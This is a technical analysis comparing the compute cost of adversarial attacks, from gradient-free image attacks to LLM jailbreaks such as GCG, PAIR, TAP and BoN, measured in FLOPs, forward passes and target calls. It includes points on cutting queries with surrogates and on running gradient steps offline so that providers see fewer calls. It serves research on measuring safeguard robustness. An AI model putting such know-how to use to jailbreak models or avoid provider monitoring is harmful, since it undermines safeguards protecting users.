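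With the 512 candidates per step that Boreiko and colleagues use for GCG, changing r from 1 to 2 raises the optimisation compute per step only from 514 to 515 forward passes. Ehghaghi and colleagues' weight of 3 allows more than enough for ranking tokens. The main extra work in ranking is multiplying the gradient at each position by the table of token embeddings. For 20 positions, a vocabulary of 150,000 and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, this takes about 25 billion FLOPs, or about 1.5 per cent of the 1,600 billion that an eight-billion-parameter model uses for a forward pass over 100 tokens. If gradients for the model's weights are turned off, the weight of 3 more than covers the gradient computation, including the forward pass that their formula leaves out.

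### A check against measured operation counts

Figures from a study of training allow a rough test of r = 1. In *Memory Savings at What Cost?*, Panchal, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models by training small added matrices, called adapters, while keeping the original weights frozen. Backpropagation then carries gradients through the frozen layers to reach the adapters but needs no gradients for the frozen weights, so the arithmetic is almost the same as in an attack on the input.

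For Llama 3.1 8B, they report 434.4 trillion FLOPs per iteration for backpropagation with activation checkpointing, and 288.7 trillion for a zeroth-order method that makes two forward passes. One forward pass therefore takes 144.35 trillion FLOPs, and an iteration of backpropagation takes as much compute as 3.01 forward passes. One forward pass, one recomputation and a backward pass with r = 1 would add up to 3.

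This reading is an inference, because Panchal and colleagues do not explain how they counted operations. If their count left out the recomputation, one forward pass plus a backward pass equivalent to two forward passes (r = 2) would also total three.

Their timings help somewhat, because elapsed time includes recomputation whether or not a counter does. With batches of 40, an iteration of checkpointed backpropagation took 1.53 times as long as a zeroth-order iteration. The expected ratio is 1.5 if r is 1 and 2 if r is 2. But running time was not closely proportional to the amount of arithmetic in these experiments. With batches of eight, checkpointing made backpropagation only 16 per cent slower, when a full recomputation should have added 50 per cent if r was 1, or 33 per cent if r was 2.

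The count for forward-mode differentiation, 432.0 trillion FLOPs, is again about three forward passes, but it is harder to interpret. Panchal and colleagues write that this method needs two matrix products per layer to carry the derivatives, while backpropagation needs only one, which fits r = 1. But one of the two products handles changes to the layer's weights, and frozen weights don't change, so an exact count should have come to about two forward passes. Perhaps the software multiplied by zeros. If instead the count treated the frozen weights as trainable, r = 2 without recomputation better explains the backpropagation figure.

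Results for the other models are mixed. Qwen 2 VL, a seven-billion-parameter model that accepts images, gives the same ratio of 3 to 2 (620.5 against 412.4). OPT, with 13 billion parameters, gives 2,458.9 against 1,301.2, so an iteration of backpropagation is equivalent to 3.78 forward passes. This means r is 1.78 with recomputation or 2.78 without it. The layer-by-layer derivation predicts neither value.

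The OPT figures are also oddly large. Panchal and colleagues list a batch size of six for that dataset and at most 800 tokens per example. At two FLOPs per parameter per token, a forward pass should then take no more than 125 trillion FLOPs, but the reported figure works out to 651 trillion. Either that run used larger batches or the count includes something else. The Llama figure is within its limit, at 144 trillion against a maximum of 224 trillion. The Llama and Qwen results are consistent with r = 1 but don't establish it, and the study's public code should show what the counter included.

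### Where the conversion breaks down

Forward-pass equivalents are comparable only if every forward pass takes the same amount of compute. A forward pass through a language model takes about 2NL FLOPs, where N is the number of parameters and L the number of tokens, so passes over longer texts take more compute. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments, the text being optimised had about 80 to 120 tokens, the model's response 180 to 320, and the judge model's input 1,800 to 2,200. If the judge is as large as the target, one judging pass takes as much compute as about 20 passes of the target over the text being optimised.

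Length also affects r. Attention, which lets each token draw on others, multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input. Backpropagation needs a gradient for each of them even when the weights are fixed, so r is 2 for this part of the computation. The compute for these products grows with the square of the length, and the formula 2NL leaves it out. In a standard transformer layer of width d that doesn't skip the tokens attention ignores, they take L/(6d) times as much compute as the products with weights. At a width of 4,096, this ratio is 0.4 per cent for 100 tokens, and r stays at 1. For 2,000 tokens, the ratio is 8 per cent and r is about 1.08. The two parts take equal compute at about 24,600 tokens, where r reaches 1.5.

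A model can score a fixed text in one forward pass because it processes all the tokens together. Generating 250 tokens takes 250 forward passes because each token depends on the ones before it. If the program stores the intermediate results for earlier tokens, each pass after the first processes only one new token. A 100-token request with a 250-token response then takes about as much arithmetic as scoring 350 tokens, or 3.5 passes over the request. A program that starts again from the beginning for each new token does about 160 times as much. The same generation can therefore be counted as one target call, 250 forward passes or 3.5 forward-pass equivalents. During its search, GCG scores a fixed target text instead of generating one, which also gives it a differentiable loss.

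Storing results can also reduce the compute needed to test candidate inputs. In most language models, a token's intermediate results depend only on that token and those before it. If 400 unchanging tokens come before the 100 that the attacker's edits can affect, a program that stores the results for the first 400 can test each candidate with about a fifth of the compute of a full pass. If the gradient step still processes all 500 tokens in both directions, it takes as much compute as ten candidate passes instead of two. Boreiko and colleagues use such a cache in a random-search attack and warn that, as a side effect, text edited token by token may split into different tokens when the model processes it afresh. Caching saves little in an image attack if the model processes the image before the request, because changing the image alters the intermediate results for everything after it.

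Some systems process an input in ways that have no useful derivative, for example by rounding pixel values or compressing the image. This is a more serious obstacle than the kink in ReLU, which affects a single point, because a rounding function is flat almost everywhere. Its derivative there is zero, so the exact gradient gives the attacker no information. A common remedy is to round in the forward pass and ignore the rounding in the backward pass. *Approximate Adjoint Models for Memory and Compute-Efficient Online Learning of Hybrid Models* (2026) describes this practice in deep learning as substituting the identity for a derivative that does not exist. The substitution adds almost no arithmetic, so r hardly changes, but the backward pass now computes the gradient of a different function. If that gradient points the wrong way, the attack may need many more steps, which r does not measure.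 A zeroth-order attack needs no substitute because its forward passes already include the rounding, but its test steps must be large enough to change the rounded values.

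## How many forward passes replace one gradient

The direct way to replace a gradient is to measure the slope of the loss for each input value in turn by finite differences. This takes two forward passes per value, or 301,056 for a 224 × 224 colour image. If a white-box step takes as much compute as two forward passes, replacing the gradient this way multiplies the compute by 150,528, the number of input values.

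*ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) makes this calculation for Inception v3, which takes images of 299 × 299 pixels. One gradient would need 536,406 passes at tens of milliseconds each, so a single step would take hours, and an attack can need hundreds of steps. The ZOO attack therefore estimates 128 slopes at a time and updates the corresponding input values after each batch. Later attacks also estimate only part of the gradient, and a few thousand passes recover much less of it than one might expect.

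### What random directions capture

Suppose the attacker measures the slope along K random directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Together these slopes give the part of the gradient g that lies in the space the directions span. With a full set of d directions, the squared slopes would add up to ‖g‖², the squared length of the gradient. No direction is special, so each contributes the same amount on average:

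expected share of ‖g‖² captured = K / d

The square root of this share is the typical cosine of the angle between the estimate and the gradient. It also measures how useful the estimate is. A short step along the estimate raises the loss by that fraction of what an equally long step along the gradient would achieve. For a 224 × 224 image:

| Directions (K) | Forward passes, two per direction | Share of squared length | Cosine |
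|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00066% | 0.0026 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.066% | 0.026 |
| 1,505 | 3,010 | 1% | 0.10 |
| 37,632 | 75,264 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 150,528 | 301,056 | 100% | 1 |

Attackers usually draw their directions independently instead of making them orthogonal. For K independent directions and d input values, a theorem in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2019) gives the captured share of the gradient's squared length as K/(d + K − 1). The difference from orthogonal directions is negligible when K is 100, but d independent directions capture only about half of the squared length, while d orthogonal ones capture all of it. Single pixel values are also directions, so 128 values picked at random capture as much on average as 128 random directions.

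Going by the table, an attack with a few thousand passes should hardly work on a large image. Such attacks do work, because the attacker only has to raise the loss enough to change the label. Suppose that an attack with the exact gradient would succeed after using a fraction f of the allowed distance, and that the gradient barely changes along the way. An attacker who uses the whole distance then needs an estimate with a cosine of only f, which takes

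K ≈ f² d

directions. If f is 5 per cent, 376 directions are enough for a 224 × 224 image. If f is 50 per cent, the attacker needs 37,632.

On such a loss, averaging K directions before taking one long step is no better than taking K short steps, each along one direction. The gains from the short steps add up in full, but the steps are nearly at right angles to each other, so the distance from the original image grows only with the square root of K.

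Results from Cheng and colleagues allow a rough check. Their plain random-direction attack on Inception v3 used 1,309 queries on average, or about 26 steps of length 2 with 50 directions each. With d = 268,203, each estimate has a cosine of about 0.014 with the true gradient, so the attack moved the image about 0.7 along the gradient in total. On the same network, Chen and colleagues found that Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack changed images by 0.37 on average. The two distances agree within a factor of two, although the images differ and the gradient's direction shifts as the image changes. The allowed distance was about 16, so f was a few per cent.

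### How dimension slows the search

The usual theoretical result comes from Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*. They consider a convex loss, one shaped like a bowl with no false minima, and a search within a bounded region of radius R where the gradient's typical size is at most G. After k steps, the error is at most proportional to

- RG/√k with gradients
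- RG√d/√k with one random direction per step

Reaching the same error therefore takes d times as many steps. Averaging several directions per step reduces the number of steps but generally not the total number of function evaluations. Duchi and colleagues also prove that no method using only noisy function values can improve on this in the worst case by more than a constant and sometimes logarithmic factor. Under suitable conditions, their error bound is smaller than an earlier one by Yurii Nesterov by a factor of √d.

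A network's loss is not convex in its input, so the theorem applies only loosely to attacks. Without assuming convexity, Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that a form of random search on a smooth loss eventually reaches a point where the gradient is arbitrarily small. Such a point need not be an adversarial example, and the updates in the final Square Attack don't meet the proof's assumptions.

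A short calculation shows where the factor d comes from and when it shrinks. Let λ be the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. A well-chosen step along the gradient then lowers the loss by about ‖g‖²/(2λ). Along a random direction the squared slope averages ‖g‖²/d, so a step short enough to be safe at curvature λ gains d times less. But if the loss bends in only a few directions, most random directions are nearly flat and the attacker can take much longer steps. The average curvature along a random direction is the sum of all the curvatures divided by d, and the slowdown falls from d to about

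r = (sum of curvatures) / (largest curvature)

(This r is unrelated to the backward-to-forward ratio.) With 100 equally curved directions and the rest flat, the slowdown is a factor of 100 instead of 150,528. Park, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Subspace Perturbation in Zeroth-Order Optimization*, call r the intrinsic dimension and prove that it replaces d in the convergence rate in favourable cases.

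Their theorem concerns fine-tuning, where the weights can move any distance, but an attacker has to keep the image close to the original. Most of a long random step goes in directions that don't help the attack but still use up the allowed distance, so low curvature probably helps an attacker less than it helps someone fine-tuning.

Knowing where the gradient lies is more useful. If an m-dimensional subspace contains a share s of ‖g‖², K random directions inside it capture a share sK/m of ‖g‖² on average. This is more than K random directions in the whole d-dimensional image space would capture whenever s > m/d.

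### Why patches alone do not improve the estimate

Zer0-Jack alters one 32 × 32 patch at a time to reduce the error of its gradient estimates. The estimate improves within a patch because a patch has only 3,072 input values. One random direction has a typical cosine of 0.018 with that patch's part of the gradient, seven times the cosine of a whole-image direction with the whole gradient, but an average patch holds only 1/49 of the squared gradient.

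Let gⱼ be the part of the gradient in patch j. One direction per patch captures on average

‖g₁‖²/3,072 + … + ‖g₄₉‖²/3,072 = ‖g‖²/3,072 = (49/150,528) ‖g‖²

Forty-nine orthogonal directions across the whole image also capture 49/150,528, or 0.033 per cent. Both take 98 forward passes. The mean squared error hardly differs either. With normally distributed directions it is 3,073 ‖g‖² for the 49 patches together and 3,072 ‖g‖² for the average of 49 whole-image estimates. (On a loss with a fixed gradient, 55 patch updates would give about 2 per cent of the gain available from the exact gradient over the same distance, and 55 sweeps 13 per cent, which is a further reason to doubt the cheaper reading of Zer0-Jack's 55 iterations.)

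Park and colleagues similarly conclude that, for model weights, low-rank, sparse and block perturbations of the same size have the same average alignment with the curvature of the loss. Their block method needed about as many iterations as the standard method, but ran up to 2.77 times as fast on a 13-billion-parameter model because it moved less data in memory. An attacker who perturbs patches of an image is unlikely to save as much time, because an image contains far less data than a model's weights.

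Any gain per pass must come from something other than the size of the patch. The attacker may gain by updating the image after each patch, so that every slope is measured at the latest image, instead of averaging 49 whole-image directions at one point. But an attacker can also update after every whole-image direction. A patch perturbation also moves the image only a seventh as far as a whole-image perturbation if each pixel changes by the same amount, which reduces the error from curvature. If the loss values are noisy, though, smaller perturbations make the slope estimates less accurate.

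Choosing the right patches can help more, because in Park and colleagues' analysis alignment varies more widely among blocks than among low-rank or sparse perturbations. If one patch held 10 per cent of the squared gradient instead of 2 per cent, a direction inside it would capture five times the average. ZOO uses this idea by sampling more often from regions where the pixels have already changed a lot. In a difficult attack on a single image, Chen and colleagues got their first success after 15,227 iterations with this sampling and 17,403 without it, or 13 per cent fewer. Zer0-Jack visits all patches equally, so it can't gain in this way.

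The attacker can also use the structure of images. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran several versions of the Square Attack on ResNet-50, each changing the same number of pixels per query.

| Pixels changed | Signs of the changes | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Independent | 401 |
| Scattered | Same within each colour channel | 339 |
| Square | Independent | 153 |
| Square | Same within each colour channel | 73 |

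Giving a square one sign per colour channel cuts the average from 153 to 73, probably because neighbouring entries of the gradient tend to agree. That doesn't explain why replacing scattered pixels with squares of independent signs cuts the average from 401 to 153, since scattered pixels would do at least as well on average if the loss had a fixed gradient. Andriushchenko and colleagues point to convolutional filters, which process an image through small square windows. A square completely covers more of these windows than any other shape of the same area, so it can produce a larger response in the first layer. Zer0-Jack perturbs each value in a patch independently, so its patches are not a uniform colour.

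### How query counts fell

The table lists attacks on Inception v3 that use the model's scores and aim for any wrong label. The figures are averages over successful attacks only, except ZOO's, which is the maximum.

| Attack | Limit on the change | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO (2017) | None, seeks a small ℓ2 change | 88.9% | Up to 384,000 |
| NES (2018) | ℓ∞ | 77.8% | 1,735 |
| Bandits, two priors (2018) | ℓ∞ | 95.4% | 1,117 |
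| Square Attack (2019) | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 99.7% | 197 |
| Random directions (2019) | ℓ2, 16.4 | 97.7% | 1,309 |
| With a surrogate (2019) | ℓ2, 16.4 | 98.1% | 745 |
| With a surrogate and tiles (2019) | ℓ2, 16.4 | 99.1% | 649 |
| Square Attack (2019) | ℓ2, 5 | 92.9% | 1,100 |

ZOO reduced the search by optimizing a perturbation of 32 × 32 pixels and enlarging it to full size. Chen and colleagues stopped after 1,500 iterations of 128 slopes each. At two passes per slope, that is 192,000 slopes and 384,000 forward passes per image. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) gives an average of more than 2 million queries for ZOO on ImageNet, but this figure may refer to attacks that aim for a particular wrong label, which are harder. When Chen and colleagues tried to make Inception v3 classify a bagel as a grand piano, the attack first succeeded after 3.9 million passes.

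The natural evolution strategies (NES) attack, from Ilyas and colleagues' work on limited queries, averages two-point estimates of the gradient. They describe it as two to three orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier gradient-estimation attacks. Better estimates can't explain this, because the derivative with respect to a random pixel captures as much of the gradient as the derivative along a random direction.

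The ℓ∞ limit explains part of the drop. It applies to each pixel separately, so an attacker wants to move all of them. Knowing the slopes of K of the d pixel values lets the attacker move only those K, for about K/d of the possible gain. Measuring slopes along K random directions instead gives weak information about every pixel, for roughly √(K/d) of the possible gain. With 1,505 slopes for a 224 × 224 image, the gain is about 1 per cent for single pixel values and 10 per cent for random directions. NES also has an easier task than ZOO because it stops at the first adversarial image within the limit, while ZOO keeps looking for a smaller change.

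In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues proved that estimators like NES are close to optimal when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Further savings would need prior knowledge, and they found two sources. Gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the attack can start each estimate from the previous one. Neighbouring pixels have similar gradient values, so the attack can treat a tile of k × k pixels as one, which divides the dimension by k². They call the resulting attack "bandits", after problems in which a player learns only the outcome of each chosen action.

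Averages over successful attacks can hide such improvements. Carrying the estimate forward cut the failure rate from 22.2 to 11.6 per cent but slightly raised the average number of queries, from 1,735 to 1,781, because the attack now succeeded on harder images. It averaged 1,214 queries on the images where NES had succeeded, and adding tiles lowered that average to 703.

Another way to reduce queries is to bias the random directions towards the gradient of a surrogate, or substitute model. Cheng and colleagues found that this reduced the average on Inception v3 from 1,309 queries to 745, and adding tiles brought it to 649. On ResNet-50, the surrogate reduced the average from 673 to 265.

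In high dimensions, a surrogate's gradient can be valuable even when it is almost at right angles to the target's. Suya and colleagues had doubted that surrogates could help in this way, because the two gradients were almost at right angles in their tests on small images. A surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.05 to the target's captures 0.25 per cent of the squared gradient, as much as about 670 random directions do on Inception v3. Cheng and colleagues derive a formula for when to use the surrogate's gradient alone. With 50 directions per step, it gives a threshold cosine of about 0.019.

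Query counts exclude the computation used to train the surrogate and to run it during the attack. Cheng and colleagues used ResNet-152 as the surrogate, which adds a forward and a backward pass to each step. These passes add little to a step that makes 50 queries, but they account for most of the computation in steps that use only the surrogate's gradient. Suya and colleagues instead started a zeroth-order attack from adversarial images that worked on local models. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this cut the average number of queries against normally trained models by more than 75 per cent.

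The Square Attack needs no surrogate. Under the ℓ∞ limit, Andriushchenko and colleagues report averages of 197 queries on Inception v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16, with medians of 24, 11 and 1. A median of 1 means that the random vertical stripes that start the attack were enough to make VGG-16 misclassify at least half of the images.

By these numbers, attacking an undefended classifier without gradients takes little extra compute. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas et al.) notes that a few gradient steps are often enough. If a backward pass takes as much compute as a forward pass, five steps are equivalent to ten forward passes, about the median for the Square Attack on ResNet-50.

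The advantage is smaller under an ℓ2 limit, where the Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries on Inception v3. The surrogate attack used fewer queries, 745, but Cheng and colleagues allowed changes more than three times as large.

Attacks that use only the predicted label initially needed more queries. *SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) reports that the number fell from about a million per image for the Boundary Attack to tens of thousands and then a few thousand. The SurFree attack is designed for budgets below a thousand queries and uses none of them to estimate gradients. Competing attacks do, and they make no progress toward a closer adversarial image while gathering an estimate. SurFree starts from an image that already fools the model, picks a random plane through that image and the original, and searches along a circle in the plane for a closer adversarial image.

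Suya and colleagues' 2023 survey found that random search performed better when the size of the change to the input is fixed, and gradient estimation performed better when the attacker wants the smallest change. The query counts here date from 2017 to 2020, and newer attacks may need fewer queries.

### When forward passes beat the gradient

All the calculations so far treat the exact gradient as the ideal. Under gradient masking, the exact gradient is useless, and a search with finite steps can do better.

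In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) tested this with SPSA, a two-point method whose random directions have entries of +1 or −1. One defence compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it, which blocks ordinary backpropagation. The defended model kept 15 per cent accuracy on ImageNet against adversarial images made for the undefended model, but SPSA reduced this to zero. Another defence, PixelDefend, first "purifies" the image through a long optimisation, in which gradients vanish. SPSA reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 75 to 10 per cent.

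Uesato and colleagues also broke a denoising defence, reducing its accuracy from 75 per cent to zero, but they used ordinary white-box gradients, so this result is not evidence for zeroth-order attacks. The defence's designers had tested it only against attacks made for a different model.

Andriushchenko and colleagues compared the Square Attack with projected gradient descent on a handwritten-digit classifier trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations, using an ℓ2 limit of 2.5 for the attacks. Projected gradient descent reduced accuracy to 69.2 per cent after one run and 36.0 per cent after 100 random restarts. One run of the Square Attack, with at most 10,000 queries, reduced it to 2.4 per cent.

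On two other digit classifiers with masked gradients, projected gradient descent needed 10,000 restarts to reduce accuracy to 4.1 and 5.0 per cent. The Square Attack reduced it to 6.1 and 2.6 per cent in one run of at most 20,000 queries. Even with one step per restart, 10,000 restarts would take at least 20,000 passes, so the gradient-free attack almost certainly used less compute here for a similar result.

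An attack that avoids backpropagation can still fail, because an estimator with very small test steps approximates the same uninformative gradient that makes the white-box attack fail. On the first digit classifier, the bandit attack left accuracy at 32.4 per cent, and SignHunter, which estimates only the signs of the gradient, left it at 94.9 per cent. Small test steps may also explain why Cheng and colleagues' random-direction attack succeeded on only 41.5 per cent of images when the model compressed them first, compared with 97.7 per cent without compression. Each test step changed a typical pixel by about one fortieth of a grey level, perhaps too little to survive the compression.

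The Square Attack has also beaten white-box results on a model without such obvious masking. Against TRADES, an adversarially trained digit classifier, it reduced accuracy to 92.58 per cent, compared with 93.33 per cent for the best previous attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed it 50 runs of 20,000 queries, or up to a million forward passes per image.

White-box attacks keep a large advantage when the gradient is informative and the model is robust. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, Uesato and colleagues measured 47 per cent accuracy under projected gradient descent and 51 per cent under SPSA. SPSA succeeded where projected gradient descent failed on 0.2 per cent of images. They describe gradient-free optimisers as orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient-based ones.

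In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019), SPSA came close to matching projected gradient descent on another robust CIFAR-10 model, leaving 64.9 per cent accuracy compared with 61.1 per cent. SPSA ran for 40 iterations with a batch size of 8,192. If the batch size is the number of directions, as in Uesato and colleagues' pseudocode, the attack could use 655,360 forward passes per image, while 40 white-box steps take the equivalent of 80 to 120.

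These images have only 3,072 input values, so each SPSA estimate captured about 73 per cent of the squared gradient. On an undefended ImageNet classifier, capturing 0.02 per cent per step was enough. Against a robust model, even an attack with the exact gradient uses much of the allowed distance, and the number of directions needed grows with the square of the fraction used.

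## Target calls, arithmetic and time as rival units

Forward-pass equivalents allow two attacks to be compared as long as every pass goes through the same network. Many attacks also use other networks. An attacker may compute gradients on a substitute model, have a second language model rewrite a request, or use a third to judge the responses, and a pass through each takes a different amount of computation. Some researchers therefore count arithmetic operations, some count only the responses that the target generates, and others measure running time. The choice of unit can change which of two attacks ranks as more efficient.

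### The case for arithmetic

Security engineers have long rated systems by the work an attacker must do to break them, and Ehghaghi and colleagues want to rate the safeguards of language models the same way. A success rate after ten attempts can't measure that work, because a model that is broken on the first attempt counts the same as one that is broken on the tenth.

The formula of two FLOPs per parameter per token gives 1.6 trillion FLOPs (1.6 TFLOPs) for a forward pass over 100 tokens through a model with eight billion parameters. Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the FLOPs for passes through every model involved, including the judge, and plot the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average compute per request. An attack stops at its first success, so a request on which it fails at all ten steps adds far more to the average than one on which it succeeds immediately.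 Their main summary figure is the average compute at which the success rate first reaches 50 per cent.

The results below are for an eight-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open language model, on 200 harmful requests from a benchmark called HarmBench.

| Attack | TFLOPs to reach 50% success | Success after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 521.2 | 52% |
| PAIR | 79.9 | 75% |
| JailBroken | 40.9 | 67% |

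GCG is the only one of the three attacks that needs the target model's weights. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request, and JailBroken uses ready-made templates. PAIR has the highest success rate after ten steps, but JailBroken reaches 50 per cent with about half as much arithmetic as PAIR. GCG needs 13 times as much arithmetic as JailBroken to reach 50 per cent.

A FLOP count covers gradients, rewriting and judging, but it is harder to interpret when the target's size changes. GCG needed 20.0 TFLOPs to reach 50 per cent success against the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested, which has half a billion parameters, and 399.7 against the version with seven billion. The larger model is about 15 times the size, so each pass takes about 15 times the arithmetic, which accounts for most of the 20-fold increase. GCG's success rate after ten steps was also lower against the larger model,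 at 73 per cent compared with 99.

JailBroken's total rose only from 8.2 to 22.8 TFLOPs, probably because the judge does much of the arithmetic and has eight billion parameters regardless of the target. Judging takes 85 to 92 per cent of the arithmetic in a JailBroken step if the target is the same size as the judge and the texts have the lengths that Ehghaghi and colleagues give. An attacker who read the responses in person would avoid all of the judge's arithmetic.

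### Checking the totals against the formula

One GCG step takes as much compute as about 131 forward passes by Ehghaghi and colleagues' count. For an eight-billion-parameter model and 100 tokens, that is

131 × 2 × 8 billion × 100 ≈ 210 TFLOPs

The reported 521 TFLOPs is enough for about two and a half steps, yet the attack still failed on 48 per cent of requests after all ten steps. If the success rate reached 50 per cent only at the tenth step, the average request must have used at least 5.3 steps, or more than 1,100 TFLOPs.

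The figure for the original Tulu model, before any safety training, is even stranger. GCG reached 50 per cent with 59.3 TFLOPs, less than a third of the compute for one step. The pseudocode may explain this, because the attacker tests the starting text before computing any gradient, so a request that succeeds at the first attempt needs only a response and a judgement. If so, 521 TFLOPs is possible for the trained model, provided that half the requests had succeeded by the sixth step at the latest and the remaining steps added only about two percentage points.

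The smallest totals have a different problem, as they are too low for the stated length of the judge's input. Ehghaghi and colleagues put that input at 1,800 to 2,200 tokens, which would take 29 to 35 TFLOPs per judgement. JailBroken's totals are only 9.2 TFLOPs on the original Tulu model and 8.2 on the smallest Qwen, which would roughly fit a judge that reads 500 tokens. The stated length may well be too high, because the judge's instructions are short and the program cuts the request and response to 2,500 characters in total, usually about 600 tokens.

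These discrepancies are too small to reverse GCG's disadvantage. The gap between PAIR and JailBroken is less certain because judging makes up a large part of both totals. The absolute figures aren't reliable enough for estimating the resources an attack needs until someone recounts them from the released code.

### The case for target calls

He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, argue for counting the responses that the target generates. Every attack without access to the weights needs these responses, whereas only some use a rewriting model or gradients. Providers also limit calls and watch for abuse, so an attacker can lose access long before running out of computing power. Anyone can count calls to a closed model, but its FLOPs are unknown because its owner does not publish its parameter count.

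Even when a model's parameter count is published, it may be the wrong number to put into the formula. One of the models He and colleagues attack, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters but uses only about 5 billion for each token, so using the full count would overstate the arithmetic 23-fold.

He and colleagues count every independently generated response as one call, even when several arrive in a batch. They also count refusals, blocked responses and responses that an attack collects while warming up. They record calls to the attacker's own models separately.

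Eleven attacks were tested on the HarmBench requests, with up to 100 calls per request. Two of them, TAP and BoN, swap ranks on Llama 3.1 8B. TAP uses a second language model to propose new versions of a request, and BoN makes random changes to it.

| Calls allowed per request | TAP | BoN |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.5% | 43.5% |
| 100 | 91.5% | 96.0% |

Which attack ranks higher depends on the number of calls allowed. TAP leads by 34 of the 200 requests at five calls, but BoN leads by only nine at 100. The evidence for TAP's early advantage is therefore stronger than the evidence that BoN overtakes it, though BoN clearly catches up.

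Repeating a harmful request raises the chance of success even without an attack. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, sent harmful requests unaltered to six language models, with some randomness in the models' responses. The average success rate was 22.7 per cent with 5 calls per request, 30.0 per cent with 15, 34.3 per cent with 36 and 36.8 per cent with 80. They used these four budgets for different families of attack, and gave every attack within a family the same budget. Comparisons within a family are therefore fair, but an attack with 80 calls has an advantage over one with 5 from repetition alone.

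Calls also vary in size. He and colleagues let ordinary models generate up to 1,024 tokens per call and reasoning models up to 3,072. They acknowledge that their unit does not measure the number of tokens, the price of access or the labour of writing templates.

### Computation that target calls leave out

A white-box gradient attack has no natural measure in target calls, because a closed service doesn't offer backward passes. An attacker with a copy of the model can test 128 candidates in a GCG step without generating a response to any of them. Ehghaghi and colleagues count the whole step as one query in their budget of ten, the same as one JailBroken template.

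A count of target calls also leaves out gradients computed on a surrogate. Luo and Han allow 15 target calls for attacks prepared this way, including GCG. Boreiko and colleagues run GCG for up to 500 steps with 512 candidates each, which can take 256,000 forward passes through the model it runs on. If that model is a surrogate, none of those passes would count toward the 15 calls.

A small surrogate can greatly reduce the computation this preparation needs. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran GCG on the half-billion-parameter Qwen model, where a step takes about 13 TFLOPs instead of 210, and tried the results on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The attack succeeded on 15 per cent of HarmBench requests and 6 per cent of those in a second benchmark. After the first few steps, further computation did not raise the low success rate.

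Surrogates can also cut the number of queries in image attacks. Suya and colleagues compared the Square Attack with a hybrid that first prepares images on four surrogates and runs the Square Attack only where those images fail. Both succeeded every time, but the hybrid used an average of 117 queries, compared with 2,317 for the Square Attack alone.

The hybrid saves 2,200 queries but adds gradient computation on four surrogates. If the surrogates are about the size of the target and a backward pass takes as much compute as a forward pass, one gradient step on all four is equivalent to eight forward passes. The hybrid therefore uses less arithmetic in total than the Square Attack alone if it takes fewer than 275 steps per image. At 100 steps, it would use about 40 per cent as much.

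Training a surrogate ImageNet classifier with a common recipe takes 90 passes over 1.28 million images, or about 346 million forward-pass equivalents, counting each backward pass as two forward passes. At 2,200 queries saved per image, an attacker would have to attack about 157,000 images to recover the compute for one surrogate. An attacker who downloads a trained model does none of this training, so the figure to use depends on whether a suitable model is already available.

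Suitable surrogates may be harder to find than published results suggest. *TransferBench*, a 2025 benchmark, tests attacks that use several surrogates and only a few target queries in 17 settings. These attacks did poorly in the harder settings, and refining them with target queries helped little or not at all. These findings are consistent with the result for Suya and colleagues' hybrid, which can fall back on a full random search of the target, but they suggest that a low query count may depend on a lucky match between surrogate and target.

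Language models that rewrite requests also add computation. In a test with at most 20 target calls per request, He and colleagues found that TAP called its rewriting model an average of 49.6 times, or at least 2.5 times per target call. On Llama 3.1 8B, with a limit of 100 target calls, TAP averaged 16.2 and BoN 27.4. If TAP also made 2.5 rewriting calls per target call there, it generated about 56 responses per request from two models of similar size, twice as many as BoN. TAP therefore appears to need fewer target calls than BoN but more arithmetic.

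### What a FLOP count leaves out

The 210 TFLOPs in one GCG step are enough to generate about 52 responses of 250 tokens with the same model. The GCG step can run unseen on the attacker's own machine, while requesting 52 responses from a service gives the provider 52 opportunities to notice the attack. He et al. object to FLOPs as the only unit because the same total can involve very different amounts of access to the target.

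FLOP counts also omit work that someone else has already done. Boreiko and colleagues, who count the FLOPs of all the models used in an attack, point out that looking up a successful text in a table would count as a zero-FLOP attack. They add that less trivial attacks also involve uncounted work, because they start from text that someone prepared earlier.

Boreiko and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons between a gradient attack and a zeroth-order attack on a FLOP scale. They tested GCG against PRS, a random search that uses the target's output probabilities. Averaged over ten models, PRS succeeded on 89 per cent of requests and GCG on 28 per cent, and PRS also did best for the compute it used. But PRS, unlike GCG, began with a prepared template and a prepared piece of added text, and the attacks had different stopping rules. The comparison therefore shows that this combination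 of preparation and random search beats GCG, but not how much of the advantage comes from random search.

Counting target calls also leaves out the work of preparing an attack. A template adds no calls until the attacker uses it, however long its author took to write it. Boreiko and colleagues argue that prepared attacks have limited practical value because developers are likely to patch newer models against them. That is a reason to expect these attacks to stop working, but while they work, they take little effort to use.

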